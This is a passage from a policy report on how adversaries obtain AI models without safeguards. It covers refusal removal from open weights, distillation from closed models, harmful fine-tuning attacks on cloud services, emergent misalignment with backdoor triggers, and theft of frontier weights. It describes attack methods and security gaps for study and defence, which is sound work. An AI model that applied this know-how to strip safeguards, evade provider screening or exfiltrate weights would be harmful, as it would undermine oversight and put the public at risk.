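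Renting also leaves traces, because a cloud company normally has the customer's account details, payment, network address and hours of use, which investigators can ask for later. False details or a stolen card would make the customer harder to trace. The company does not usually read what its customers run, so it is less likely than a closed model's developer to notice misuse as it happens. A person who runs a small model at home leaves little more than a record of the download, which looks the same as a researcher's.

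### Learning from closed models

A closed model with working safeguards can help someone make an open model more dangerous. Kaunismaa and colleagues asked closed models harmless questions about topics related to a dangerous one, then trained open models that don't refuse requests on the answers. Each question was permissible, so a filter that judges requests one at a time was unlikely to block it.

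The team scored the results on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. The gain of about 40 per cent reported earlier was for the best of four open models, and the smallest closed 25 per cent of its gap. The gain was larger when the answers came from newer closed models. With answers from Claude 4 Opus, the best open model closed 71 per cent of its original gap to the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Safeguards helped somewhat. In a direct comparison, training on harmless answers closed 34 per cent of the gap, while training on harmful ones closed 51 per cent.

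Nobody tested the chemistry, and another AI model scored the answers. The scoring model's preferences matched human experts' 88 per cent of the time, but it caught only about half of the errors the researchers planted in otherwise good answers. One wrong detail can make a chemical procedure useless, so the true gain may be smaller than measured. The method could also be improved. The researchers suggest that closed developers vet customers who want advanced scientific help.

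### Why a release cannot be recalled

A copied model runs without any connection to its developer. The developer can delete the original page, change the licence or publish a safer version, but none of this changes copies already on other people's disks. Users get a correction only if they choose to download it.

Repackaging makes removal even harder. One of the three accounts that dominated the compressed copies had 936 of them. It disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, but the team reports that copies of those models persist elsewhere. The team's list of altered models covers only Hugging Face, so it leaves out copies on Chinese sites and private servers.

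The risk from a released model can also grow after release, because anyone can later apply a better method of removing refusals or train it on answers from a newer closed model. A developer's tests can only cover the attacks and training data available at the time. This is the main reason to build resistance into the weights before release, although TAR, SEAM and data filtering have so far provided only part of the resistance an open release would need.

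### The case for open weights

The permanence of open releases worries security agencies, but it is useful to people who depend on a model. According to the UK AI Security Institute, users of open weights can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their own work and pay only for computing, and no provider can change or withdraw the model. Some safety research also requires access to the weights. Casper and colleagues point to independent safety studies of DeepSeek R1, and nearly all the experiments on tampering described so far used open models.

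Mozilla gives examples of people whom the large companies serve badly. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that works on their phones without a signal. Open models also help security teams, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to respond to a break-in in 2026, according to *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026).

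People who study or make altered models disagree about whether sharing them is acceptable. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote Heretic, told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could alter models themselves but saw a difference between that and distributing altered models to everyone. Andrew Arditi, whose research made abliteration possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

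Woodward's distinction is more persuasive when applied to people with little skill. A ready-made model saves an expert only a few hours, but it may give a novice something they could not have made. Some benefits of open weights do not depend on tolerating ready-made altered models. The cassava model would work just as well if Hugging Face hosted no abliterated chatbots, though some safety researchers would lose a useful source of models to test.

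### What governments and developers did in 2026

Udinmwen reports that in August 2026 the US government was considering a ban on open-weight AI. By September, according to Mozilla, Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". An American ban on publishing weights would not by itself have stopped Chinese developers, whose models include GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek, from publishing theirs. It would also have left every earlier release in circulation.

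Restricting the distribution of altered models is a narrower option. 10a Labs suggests that action against the few large repackagers would affect more of the supply than action against individual makers. This could make altered models harder for novices to find, but it would not stop anyone who can use Heretic. It would also affect lawful businesses that rely on the same channels.

Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October the company removed a version of GLM-5.3 advertised for offensive hacking. Similar models were still on the site in November, and the company did not tell Stokel-Walker why it had removed only that one. A model without refusals does not clearly break the policy, because its maker can say it was not designed for any particular purpose.

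The British and American governments also tested Kimi K3. Their results came out four days before the date Moonshot had set for releasing the weights, which gave defenders little warning. The UK AI Security Institute recommends combining measures in training, safeguards, auditing and access, and says no current approach guarantees safety.

Developers differ widely in what they test before release. OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing the weights by training it to be as harmful as possible. Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, according to CAISI. It was more cautious with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports.

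People with access to the weights could remove those controls. According to Stokel-Walker, Anthropic found in September that GLM-5.3 with its safety restrictions removed complied with every harmful request in one set of tests. Two weeks may have been enough to improve the model's refusals, but a test of refusals is weak evidence about an open model's safety unless someone also tries to remove them. CAISI did not try to remove GLM-5.2's refusals, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

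### Open models on the six measures

An adversary can run a small altered open model on their own computer or one of the largest on rented chips. The table compares these two main options.

| Measure | Small model at home | Largest models on rented chips |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Usually complies, but quality varies between downloads | Can comply with nearly everything if the alteration is done well |
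| Capability reached | Far below the best closed models | Roughly three to seven months behind them |
| Cost per useful answer | Almost nothing on a computer the adversary already owns | Tens of dollars an hour, so cheap only with heavy use |
| Visibility | Little beyond the original download | Rental records, but usually not the prompts |
| Withdrawal | Nobody can withdraw the copy | The host can close the account, but the weights remain available |
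| Harm to other users | None while the copy stays private | None while the copy stays private |

The entry for reliability in small models draws partly on a 2025 survey by Sokhansanj, which 10a Labs cites. The survey covered 8,608 altered models and found that they complied with 74 per cent of unsafe requests. This rate is lower than the best laboratory results for abliteration, probably because many of the people who altered the models are amateurs.

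Open models can also be cheaper for difficult work. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, the UK AI Security Institute put the cost per task at $6.12 for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, based on the developers' advertised prices. In a similar comparison, DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These prices depend on a developer keeping its chips busy with many customers, so an adversary who rents a whole server for occasional questions would pay far more per answer.

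## Fine-tuning services for closed and open models

A customer of a fine-tuning service can change a model's weights without having a copy of them. Several companies sell such services for closed models, whose weights most outsiders could otherwise change only if they stole them. Unlike the developer of a downloaded model, the provider can reject training examples, refuse to run the fine-tuned model, monitor its use and withdraw it later.

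### From upload to serving

The customer starts with a file of examples, each pairing a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. OpenAI's guide to its service, *Supervised fine-tuning*, requires at least 10 examples and suggests starting with 50 good ones. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends a minimum of 100 to 500.

Some providers then screen the file. Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, checks training data for hate, self-harm, violence and other harmful content. If it finds material above a set severity, the job fails. Microsoft then tells the customer which types of harm it found and doesn't charge for the job.

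Training is quick. One OpenAI customer posted a job log on the company's forum, under the title *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*. OpenAI's system took seven seconds to validate the files and about 47 minutes to train a version of GPT-4.1 mini. Microsoft trains with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged, so other customers' models are unaffected.

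Next, the provider may test the finished model. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including instructions for illegal acts, encouragement of self-harm and sexual content involving children. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. This helps honest customers repair their data but also gives an adversary some idea of what to change. An internal error stopped the job in the forum post at this stage, so the customer had a trained model they could not use.

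A model that passes stays on the provider's servers, and the customer sends it prompts as with any other model. The provider can monitor those prompts too. OpenAI's *Safety checks* warns that a whole organisation can lose access after repeated violations of OpenAI's policies. In November 2026, Google introduced anonymous labels that companies can attach to each of their users' requests, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. The labels let Google trace a violation to one person without having to act against the whole company.

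Providers can also withdraw a model long after training it. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists 23 October 2026 as the removal date for all fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, as part of the routine retirement of old models. Anyone who has removed the refusals from one of them stands to lose it then, along with every other customer. An abliterated Llama model from the same period will still run on its owner's computer.

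### What customers could fine-tune in late 2026

As of late 2026, most closed models that customers can fine-tune are old or small, and OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. In May, OpenAI stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. In July, it also excluded organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new fine-tuning jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January, OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, including all versions fine-tuned by customers.

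Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* shows that the company offered a wider choice of models for fine-tuning than OpenAI in the middle of the year. Microsoft continued to offer GPT-4o for fine-tuning after OpenAI stopped, but only to existing customers. It said that hundreds of them were using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Fine-tuning of GPT-5 was available only by invitation.

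Google released three Gemini 4 models in November, but the only new fine-tuning option it announced that month was for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offered fine-tuning for one Anthropic model, Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024. The other models listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* were Amazon's own models and Meta's open-weight Llama models.

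| Service | Closed models | Who could fine-tune them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2026 | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Organisations that had recently used a fine-tuned model |
| Microsoft, mid-2026 | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Azure customers, with GPT-4o limited to existing ones and GPT-5 to those invited |
| Google, November 2026 | Gemini 3.8 Flash and some earlier Gemini models | Google Cloud customers |
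| Amazon, July 2026 | Amazon's Nova models, Claude 3 Haiku | AWS customers |

Most of these services use supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Microsoft also offers preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning, which rewards answers that an automatic grader scores highly. An adversary can remove a model's refusals with supervised fine-tuning alone.

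The providers' instructions contain little about checking who a customer is. Microsoft requires an Azure subscription, which anyone can open for free, and a project in which the customer has the right role. The role determines which employees may deploy a model and does not verify the company's identity. Providers are sometimes stricter about particular models. In *Allowlist request*, a June 2026 post on Google's developer forum, a customer asked for permission to fine-tune Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was not yet open to everyone.

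Providers can restrict access further when they consider a model dangerous. Google limits the cybersecurity versions of Gemini 4 to organisations that it has approved for defensive work. As Casper and colleagues point out, companies that serve a model through an API can use "Know Your Customer" checks, and they could apply the same checks to fine-tuning. OpenAI's restrictions may be a bigger obstacle than a document check, because an adversary who loses an account cannot start again with a new one.

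### Services that train open models

The same cloud companies also fine-tune open-weight models. Microsoft's options include Llama 3.3 with 70 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Google's customers can retrain every weight of models such as Llama 3.1 or use LoRA, according to Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*. In March 2026, Amazon added 12 open models to a service that manages all the hardware for the customer. The largest was gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

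Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has built its business around customisation. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company released a model called Inkling in July. Anyone can download the full weights from Hugging Face or fine-tune the model on the company's service, Tinker.

Some services for open models also let customers export the fine-tuned weights. The provider then has no more control over the model than a developer has over any other downloaded model. Blocking exports would not help much, because the customer could download the original model and repeat the training on rented chips with the same training file.

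A provider that refuses to serve an adversary therefore mainly removes a convenience. That can still matter to someone with little skill, because the service handles the difficult job of running training software across several chips. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) covers both downloaded weights and use through Tinker, including modified versions of the model. The company can enforce the policy on Tinker by closing an account, but it would have to identify someone using a downloaded copy and take them to court.

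### Experiments on OpenAI's models

In the best-known attack on a fine-tuning service, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples for less than $0.20. A policy brief on this work from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) reports that the resulting models complied with a wide range of harmful requests, including requests to write malware and hate speech.

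Fine-tuning a model on ten examples can noticeably change its refusals, although Microsoft tells its customers that ten are too few to noticeably influence a model's responses. Microsoft's advice is probably sound for a company teaching a model a new task.

By 2024, OpenAI had added automated checks to its fine-tuning service. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested these checks on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The researchers trained each model on a file that included harmful questions with helpful answers, then scored its replies to 50 harmful requests for willingness and quality. All four models learned moderate to significant amounts of harmful behaviour. OpenAI tested the fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, flagged both and disabled them. It did not run such a test on GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4, which remained usable.

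This encouraging result for OpenAI did not last. Bowen and colleagues modified the training data and obtained a version of GPT-4o that gave detailed answers to nearly any harmful request, with reported refusal rates below 4 per cent.

Bowen and colleagues also trained 24 open models of 1.5 to 72 billion weights and found that larger ones generally learned harmful behaviour faster from a small amount of harmful data, although Google's Gemma 2 family showed the opposite trend. In the attacks by Hossain and colleagues, larger models were not clearly easier or harder to alter. But Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful result from many attempts, while Bowen and colleagues measured how much a model learned from limited exposure. The latter matters more to a fine-tuning service, where screening limits how much harmful data an adversary can use.

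### Later attacks on three providers

The next experiment, in *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), covered the strongest models that three companies then let customers fine-tune. The researchers attacked GPT-4.1 and several older OpenAI models, three of Google's Gemini models, and Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's service. They trained the models with 100 harmful examples, then scored their answers to 60 harmful prompts on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest method, a form of the jailbreak-tuning that Hossain and colleagues later used on open models, scored close to 1 on nearly every model.

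Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was less effective. It brought GPT-4o to only about 0.35, while even a milder variant of jailbreak-tuning reached 0.7 or more. Jobs on closed models cost about $50 on average and took 1.5 to 4 hours. Three of the four OpenAI models tested for general knowledge scored about as well after jailbreak-tuning as before, but GPT-4.1 mini scored worse.

OpenAI and Amazon both screened customers' training, but researchers have got harmful training past both companies' screening. Google's service had no such screening at the time, so Murphy and colleagues could use it to estimate how much screening helps. They compared unrestricted harmful training with the limited kind that had got past the other companies' screening. The unrestricted training scored around 50 percentage points higher on Gemini 1.5 Flash, but only 10 to 20 points higher on the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash, because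 the limited training had already caused most of the harm there.

Screening therefore weakened the attack but did not stop it. Google may have added checks since then, but the steps in its July 2026 guide still include only an optional quality test and no safety test.

Murphy and colleagues argue that companies should treat the release of any fine-tunable model as also releasing its "evil twin", equally capable but willing to do anything. This is fair for open-weight models. For closed models, it holds only if the provider fails to notice the twin, because the provider runs it, can read what people ask it and can switch it off.

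Better inspection is possible but difficult. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) found that OpenAI's standard tool for flagging harmful text flagged nothing in most of the attack datasets tested, and proposed using AI agents as auditors.

Stricter filters also block honest customers. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one customer insists that a rejected dataset was clean and complied with every policy. Another complains that the same data was blocked a month after they prepared it. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether these complaints are justified, but a business that cannot predict whether its data will pass has good reason to go elsewhere.

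Providers also need checks at more than one stage. Li and colleagues found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks in another. Filtering the training file doesn't show how the model will generalise from it, and testing the finished model covers only the prompts the provider thought to include. Monitoring the model in use can catch problems that both miss.

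### Customers who tamper by accident

Most customers fine-tune a model to do a particular job, but even harmless training data can weaken its refusals. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that most well-intentioned developers are probably unaware that they are deploying a less safe model. This is likely, since a company that trains a model to answer billing questions will test it on those, not on requests for malware.

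A provider's own tests are most useful in these cases, because an honest customer is not trying to evade them, but they do not cover everything that can go wrong. Bowen and colleagues imagined a company that wants a politically balanced model for editing news articles but trains it on articles that lean one way. To simulate this, they used a file of 5,000 examples that included up to 100 slanted answers about Joe Biden, written in the style of a Fox News personality. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o all learned significant political bias. OpenAI's checks blocked only GPT-4o mini.

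None of OpenAI's 13 test categories directly covers political balance. A biased editing model might refuse every dangerous request and still mislead the newspaper's readers, who would not know that anyone had altered the model.

### Emergent misalignment

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can also make it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Emergent Misalignment*. They used OpenAI's service to train GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples, in each of which the model's answer contained a security flaw that it did not mention to the user. In conversations unrelated to code, the trained model gave malicious advice and said that AI should enslave humans. Betley and colleagues selected questions that brought out the behaviour, and about 20 per cent of the trained model's answers to them were misaligned, compared with none of the original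 model's. The rate in ordinary use would probably be lower.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a computer security class, and training on the same flaws did not make the model misbehave elsewhere. The model trained without that context seems to have learned something about the character of an assistant that secretly harms its users, not just a habit of writing bad code.

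Unlike a model that has lost its refusals, the one Betley and colleagues altered in this way still refused most harmful requests. It would therefore be a poor tool for a criminal, and a provider that tests only refusals could easily miss the problem. They also trained a version with a backdoor that made it misbehave only when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. Ordinary tests would not reveal the backdoor unless they happened to include the trigger.

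*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) later reported the same effect in models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. It appeared in models with as few as half a billion weights. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers traced the effect partly to internal features associated with a "toxic persona" and found that training on a few hundred harmless examples could restore the model's alignment. A provider that notices the problem may therefore be able to repair a customer's model, although a hidden trigger would make it harder to tell whether the repair had worked.

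A company could plausibly cause emergent misalignment by accident, for example by training a coding assistant on years of its own software without checking that code for flaws. Real software normally contains far more sound code than the experimental data did, which should weaken the effect. The risk is greater for a company that gets its data from outside, because the supplier could plant flaws.

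### What the service costs an adversary

The earlier formula for the cost of a useful answer, c = (bA + p) / s, can be adapted to a fine-tuning service. An adversary who loses their account also loses the altered model, so A now includes the price of training another one. Suppose again that an account costs $20, that a prompt costs $0.05, and that each prompt carries a 2 per cent chance of a ban. If a training job costs $50 and the altered model gives a useful answer 90 per cent of the time, then

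c = (0.02 × 70 + 0.05) / 0.9 ≈ $1.61

If only one job in four gets past the provider's checks and the adversary pays for all of them, A rises to $220 and the cost per answer rises from $1.61 to about $4.94. Both costs per answer are lower than the $9 for unreliable prompting in the earlier example, but higher than the $0.50 for someone who already has a universal jailbreak. At $1.61 per answer, the service is cheaper than the $500 tampered open model for roughly the first 320 answers.

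The calculation assumes that the adversary can always open another account. At OpenAI, a banned customer can no longer open one, so the altered model would give about 45 useful answers on average before the adversary lost access permanently.

### Fine-tuning services on the six measures

The table compares altering a closed model through a service with using a service to alter an open one.

| Measure | Closed model | Open model |
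|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Nearly full compliance if the training passes the checks | Similar, and the adversary can try elsewhere after a rejection |
| Capability reached | Mostly older or smaller closed models | The open models that the service supports |
| Cost per useful answer | About $50 a job in 2025, plus use and lost accounts | Training fees, then hosting or the adversary's own hardware |
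| Visibility | Provider receives the training data and every prompt | The same until the customer exports the weights |
| Withdrawal | Provider can block the model or close the account | Provider loses control once the customer exports the weights |
| Harm to other users | Limited to people who use the customer's version | The same, unless the customer passes the model on |

The experiments show what a malicious customer could do, but not how often customers do it. Providers can find this out much more easily, because they receive the training files and can compare them with how customers later use their models. A count of the jobs each provider blocks would give outsiders some idea of the scale, but it would omit successful attempts and include some honest mistakes.

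A determined adversary would have reason to use an open model instead, mainly because of capability. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and Claude 3 Haiku is older, while the best open models trail the best closed ones by only a few months. Someone with the skill to alter a large open model would usually get a more capable result, and no provider would be monitoring the training. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5 are newer, so a customer who could get harmful training past the checks on either would gain more. Fine-tuning services also remain attractive to an adversary who can write a file of examples but cannot run a server.

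This could change quickly if a company let customers fine-tune its strongest model. An adversary could then train the best closed model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, and only the provider's checks and monitoring could prevent this.

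## Leaked and stolen weights

Customers of fine-tuning services can alter only the closed models that providers choose to offer, and most of those are old or small. An outsider who wants the weights of a leading closed model has to take them without the developer's permission. Getting the weights is the hard part. A successful thief can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and can alter it as freely as one whose weights are openly released.

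### RAND's 38 attack vectors

For its 2024 study, RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. With their help, it listed 38 ways an attacker could get closer to the weights or steal them, grouped into nine categories. Most of these attack vectors have already been used against other digital systems.

| Category | Vectors | General idea |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Making the developer's machines run the attacker's software |
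| Compromising credentials | 4 | Using passwords, keys or accounts that belong to someone else |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Exploiting flaws in the system that decides who gets in |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less protected copy or entrance |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Exploiting machine-learning software, or imitating a model through its answers |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching isolated systems or intercepting signals |
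| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Getting into buildings and machines, up to a military takeover |
| Supply chain | 3 | Going through suppliers of equipment, software or services |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing, pressuring or planting people |

The experts scored each attack vector from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) for each of the five classes of attacker, OC1 to OC5. A score roughly represents the chance that one operation of that class could carry out the attack on an average technology company with only basic security. Leading AI developers should be harder targets. An attack counts as a success even if it only brings the thief closer to the weights, so a high score for one vector does not mean that a complete theft is likely.

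If a theft takes three steps and each has a 50 per cent chance of working, a single operation succeeds 0.5³ = 12.5 per cent of the time. If ten such operations try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.875¹⁰, or about 74 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, because a developer that notices one can fix the weakness behind it. Even so, a developer with many determined enemies needs much better odds against each attempt than one with few.

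### Where criminals stop and states continue

RAND considers eight of the 38 attack vectors probably infeasible for criminals but feasible for states. These eight scored 1 for every class up to OC3, which includes criminal syndicates, and more than 1 for OC4 or OC5. That leaves as many as 30 vectors that criminals or insiders might use.

RAND generally places each recommended defence at the lowest security level whose attackers could carry out the attack it protects against. Defences that first appear at the level meant to stop state attackers include protecting the machines that store weights against eavesdropping and auditing the source code of the hardware that staff use. This suggests that states' advantage over criminals is greatest in attacks on equipment and isolated systems. Both can carry out ordinary break-ins through software flaws and stolen passwords.

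The experts agreed much more about what criminals can do than about what states can do. They disagreed most about attacks that pick up signals leaking from equipment and about whether attackers have easy access to many undisclosed software flaws. On the AI-specific attacks, most agreed only that their feasibility was very uncertain.

A budget for one operation also understates a state's advantage, because states reuse their tools and access, so each further attack costs far less than starting from nothing. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and a statement by the FBI director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers.

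The estimates date from 2024, and RAND warned that feasibility could change substantially, which may already have happened. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports the company's view that one person with AI can now do what once took a state. If so, attacker classes defined partly by headcount underestimate small groups. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) describes a more concrete case, in which researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI reached OpenAI's private code during security testing. Code is much less valuable to a thief than weights and usually easier to copy out, so the test does not show that Hacktron could have taken a model.

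### Five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match its five classes of attacker. A system at a given level can probably stop attackers in the class with the same number. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

SL1 consists of precautions that most companies can buy, such as multifactor authentication, access logs and commercial security software. At SL2, the developer keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them whenever they move and brings in outsiders to test its defences. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

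SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The developer gives fewer people access to the weights and makes them work through software that makes the weights hard to copy. This is practical because most jobs that use a model don't require anyone to read the whole file. SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, on the assumption that an attacker will get past one.

SL4 is meant to protect against standard operations by leading states, and SL5 against their top-priority operations. At SL4, the stored weights are isolated and hardware limits how fast data can leave.

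### The attackers that developers plan for

On 4 December 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, attributes the ratings to two people familiar with the matter and describes SL3 as enough to keep out criminals. A company just below SL3 falls short of that standard, so a well-organised criminal syndicate might be able to steal its weights.

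Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders cannot see many of the SL3 measures. But the company had already conceded in an August risk report, as Faisal recounts, that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It described sophisticated insiders, and states using new chains of undisclosed software flaws, as "out of scope" for its current safeguards. This implies that Anthropic aims to stop criminals, less capable insiders and states that rely on familiar techniques. The company added that no frontier developer could yet stop the attackers it had excluded.

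RAND wrote in 2026 that most frontier developers might already have the measures for the lower security levels in place. Reaching the upper levels would change how a company works. In *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026), Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, says better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can access. These changes could slow the development of new models, which gives each company a reason to wait for its competitors to adopt them first.

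Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks governments should require the companies to do more. Rosen wants the US government to share classified threat assessments and expertise with the companies. Both proposals address the difficulty private companies have in planning against attacks that only intelligence agencies know about.

### Leaks and breaches so far

In 2024, RAND knew of one, and possibly two, irreversible leaks of leading models. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral.

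Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted them online for anyone to download. In January 2024, Mistral's chief executive confirmed the leak of a model that press reports described as close to GPT-4 in performance. He blamed an employee of a customer with early access. Neither leak required anyone to break into the developer's systems, because people outside the company already had copies. Each additional holder might pass the file on, which is why reducing the number of copies is a large part of RAND's higher security levels.

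The most relevant criminal case so far is the breach of Fireworks AI, an American company that runs mostly open models for more than 10,000 customers. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two security bulletins. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks found that an intruder was using its internal credentials to reach keys and tokens customers had stored with it. It initially reported no evidence that the intruder had reached customers' models. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security company Palo Alto Networks, it reported that the intruder had also reached datasets and "incomplete model weights" for a limited set of accounts.

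In a further breach on 24 October, intruders got into Fireworks' development machines through an attack on an outside cloud provider. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) ties the incomplete models to the early October breach. Fireworks linked that breach to a criminal group but did not say who was behind the later one.

The stolen weights may be less significant than they sound. "Incomplete" could mean a model partway through training or only some of the files, and Fireworks has not named the customers or said what the intruder did with the weights. Since the company specialises in open models, the weights may well have been customised versions of models anyone can download. In that case, the intruder took the customer's training work but gained little new capability.

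The intruders also seem to have wanted model access they could sell. Fireworks described the attack as part of a wave of "LLMjacking", in which criminals hijack a company's access to AI models and resell it (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim cut off access. Reselling access requires no weights, chips or engineers, and the victim pays the bill. But the provider's filters remain in place, so hijacked access is a poor substitute for stolen weights for someone who wants a model without safeguards.

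### How much the lack of reports proves

By early December 2026, no theft of a leading closed model's weights had become public. The accounts of the *Financial Times* report describe how vulnerable the developers are but mention no theft.

The public record is weak evidence about whether states have stolen weights. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and most such intruders stay in a network for years before anyone discovers them. A state that had stolen a model would also want to keep using it quietly. The developer might not know about the theft, or might prefer not to announce it.

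Silence is more reassuring about criminals, who usually need publicity or customers to make money. They might demand a ransom, offer the model for sale or publish it, and any of these could expose the theft. Let p be the chance, before considering the silence, that a theft has happened, and d the chance that a theft would have become public by now. The chance of a theft given no reports is then

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

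Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a state has stolen a model's weights, and the same chance that criminals have. If only a tenth of state thefts become public, the absence of a public report lowers the chance of a state theft to 18 per cent. If four-fifths of criminal thefts become public, it lowers the chance of a criminal theft to about 5 per cent. These inputs are guesses, but the absence of a report is stronger evidence against criminal theft as long as criminal thefts are more likely than state thefts to become public.

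American agencies accuse Chinese AI companies of collecting billions of tokens of output from closed models as recently as mid-2026. This is some indirect evidence that the companies don't have the weights, because a company that did could generate the text on its own machines. But an intelligence service might steal a model and keep it from its country's companies, so their behaviour is weak evidence about what the service holds.

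### What a thief needs afterwards

A thief can't use a stolen model until they have moved it and can run it. Moving one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, takes about 22 hours over a connection that carries 100 million bits a second, and about 13 minutes over one a hundred times faster. Frontier weights may fill several terabytes, and a transfer of that size stands out on a well-monitored network unless the developer routinely moves files that large.

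The hardware limits at SL4 restrict how fast data can leave a server. If a server produces 5,000 tokens a second for customers, at about four bytes each, it needs to send out only 20,000 bytes a second. At that rate, copying one terabyte would take about 19 months. A limit near that figure would hardly affect customers but would make copying the weights through that connection very slow. Developers would have to limit the combined output of all their servers, because an intruder on many machines could otherwise take a piece of the weights from each. The limit is also harder to apply in research, where staff have legitimate reasons to move whole models.

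The thief then needs to know the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and connections that the weights fit into. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights. It is small enough for an engineer to remember, many employees need to know it, and a thief might work it out from the structure of the weight file. Closed models may also depend on software that the developer wrote to run them on its own machines. Without it, the thief's engineers would have to adapt public software, which could take weeks and make the model run more slowly.

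A thief would need relatively few chips just to run a stolen model. A one-terabyte model needs at least eight Nvidia H200s, which is one standard server. At the $32 an hour assumed earlier, renting that server would cost about $23,000 a month. A criminal group on an OC3 budget of $1 million could afford that, though the cloud company might investigate. A state could use its own machines. Serving thousands of users, or training the model much further, would take many more chips, and American export controls could make it hard for a Chinese thief to get them.

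Finding skilled staff may be the greatest difficulty for criminals, because people who can break into a network usually cannot run a frontier model across several servers. A gang could avoid this problem by selling the weights to somebody who has both chips and engineers, or by extorting the developer with a threat to publish them.

### Versions that already comply

A thief with access to a developer's internal files may not have to tamper with the model, because they could steal a version that already doesn't refuse requests. Developers keep the base model from before alignment training and snapshots from during it. They also make versions with the refusals removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, to measure how dangerous a model could become.

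A version trained to follow instructions without refusing would suit most adversaries better than a base model, which has not learned to follow instructions and may still refuse some harmful requests.

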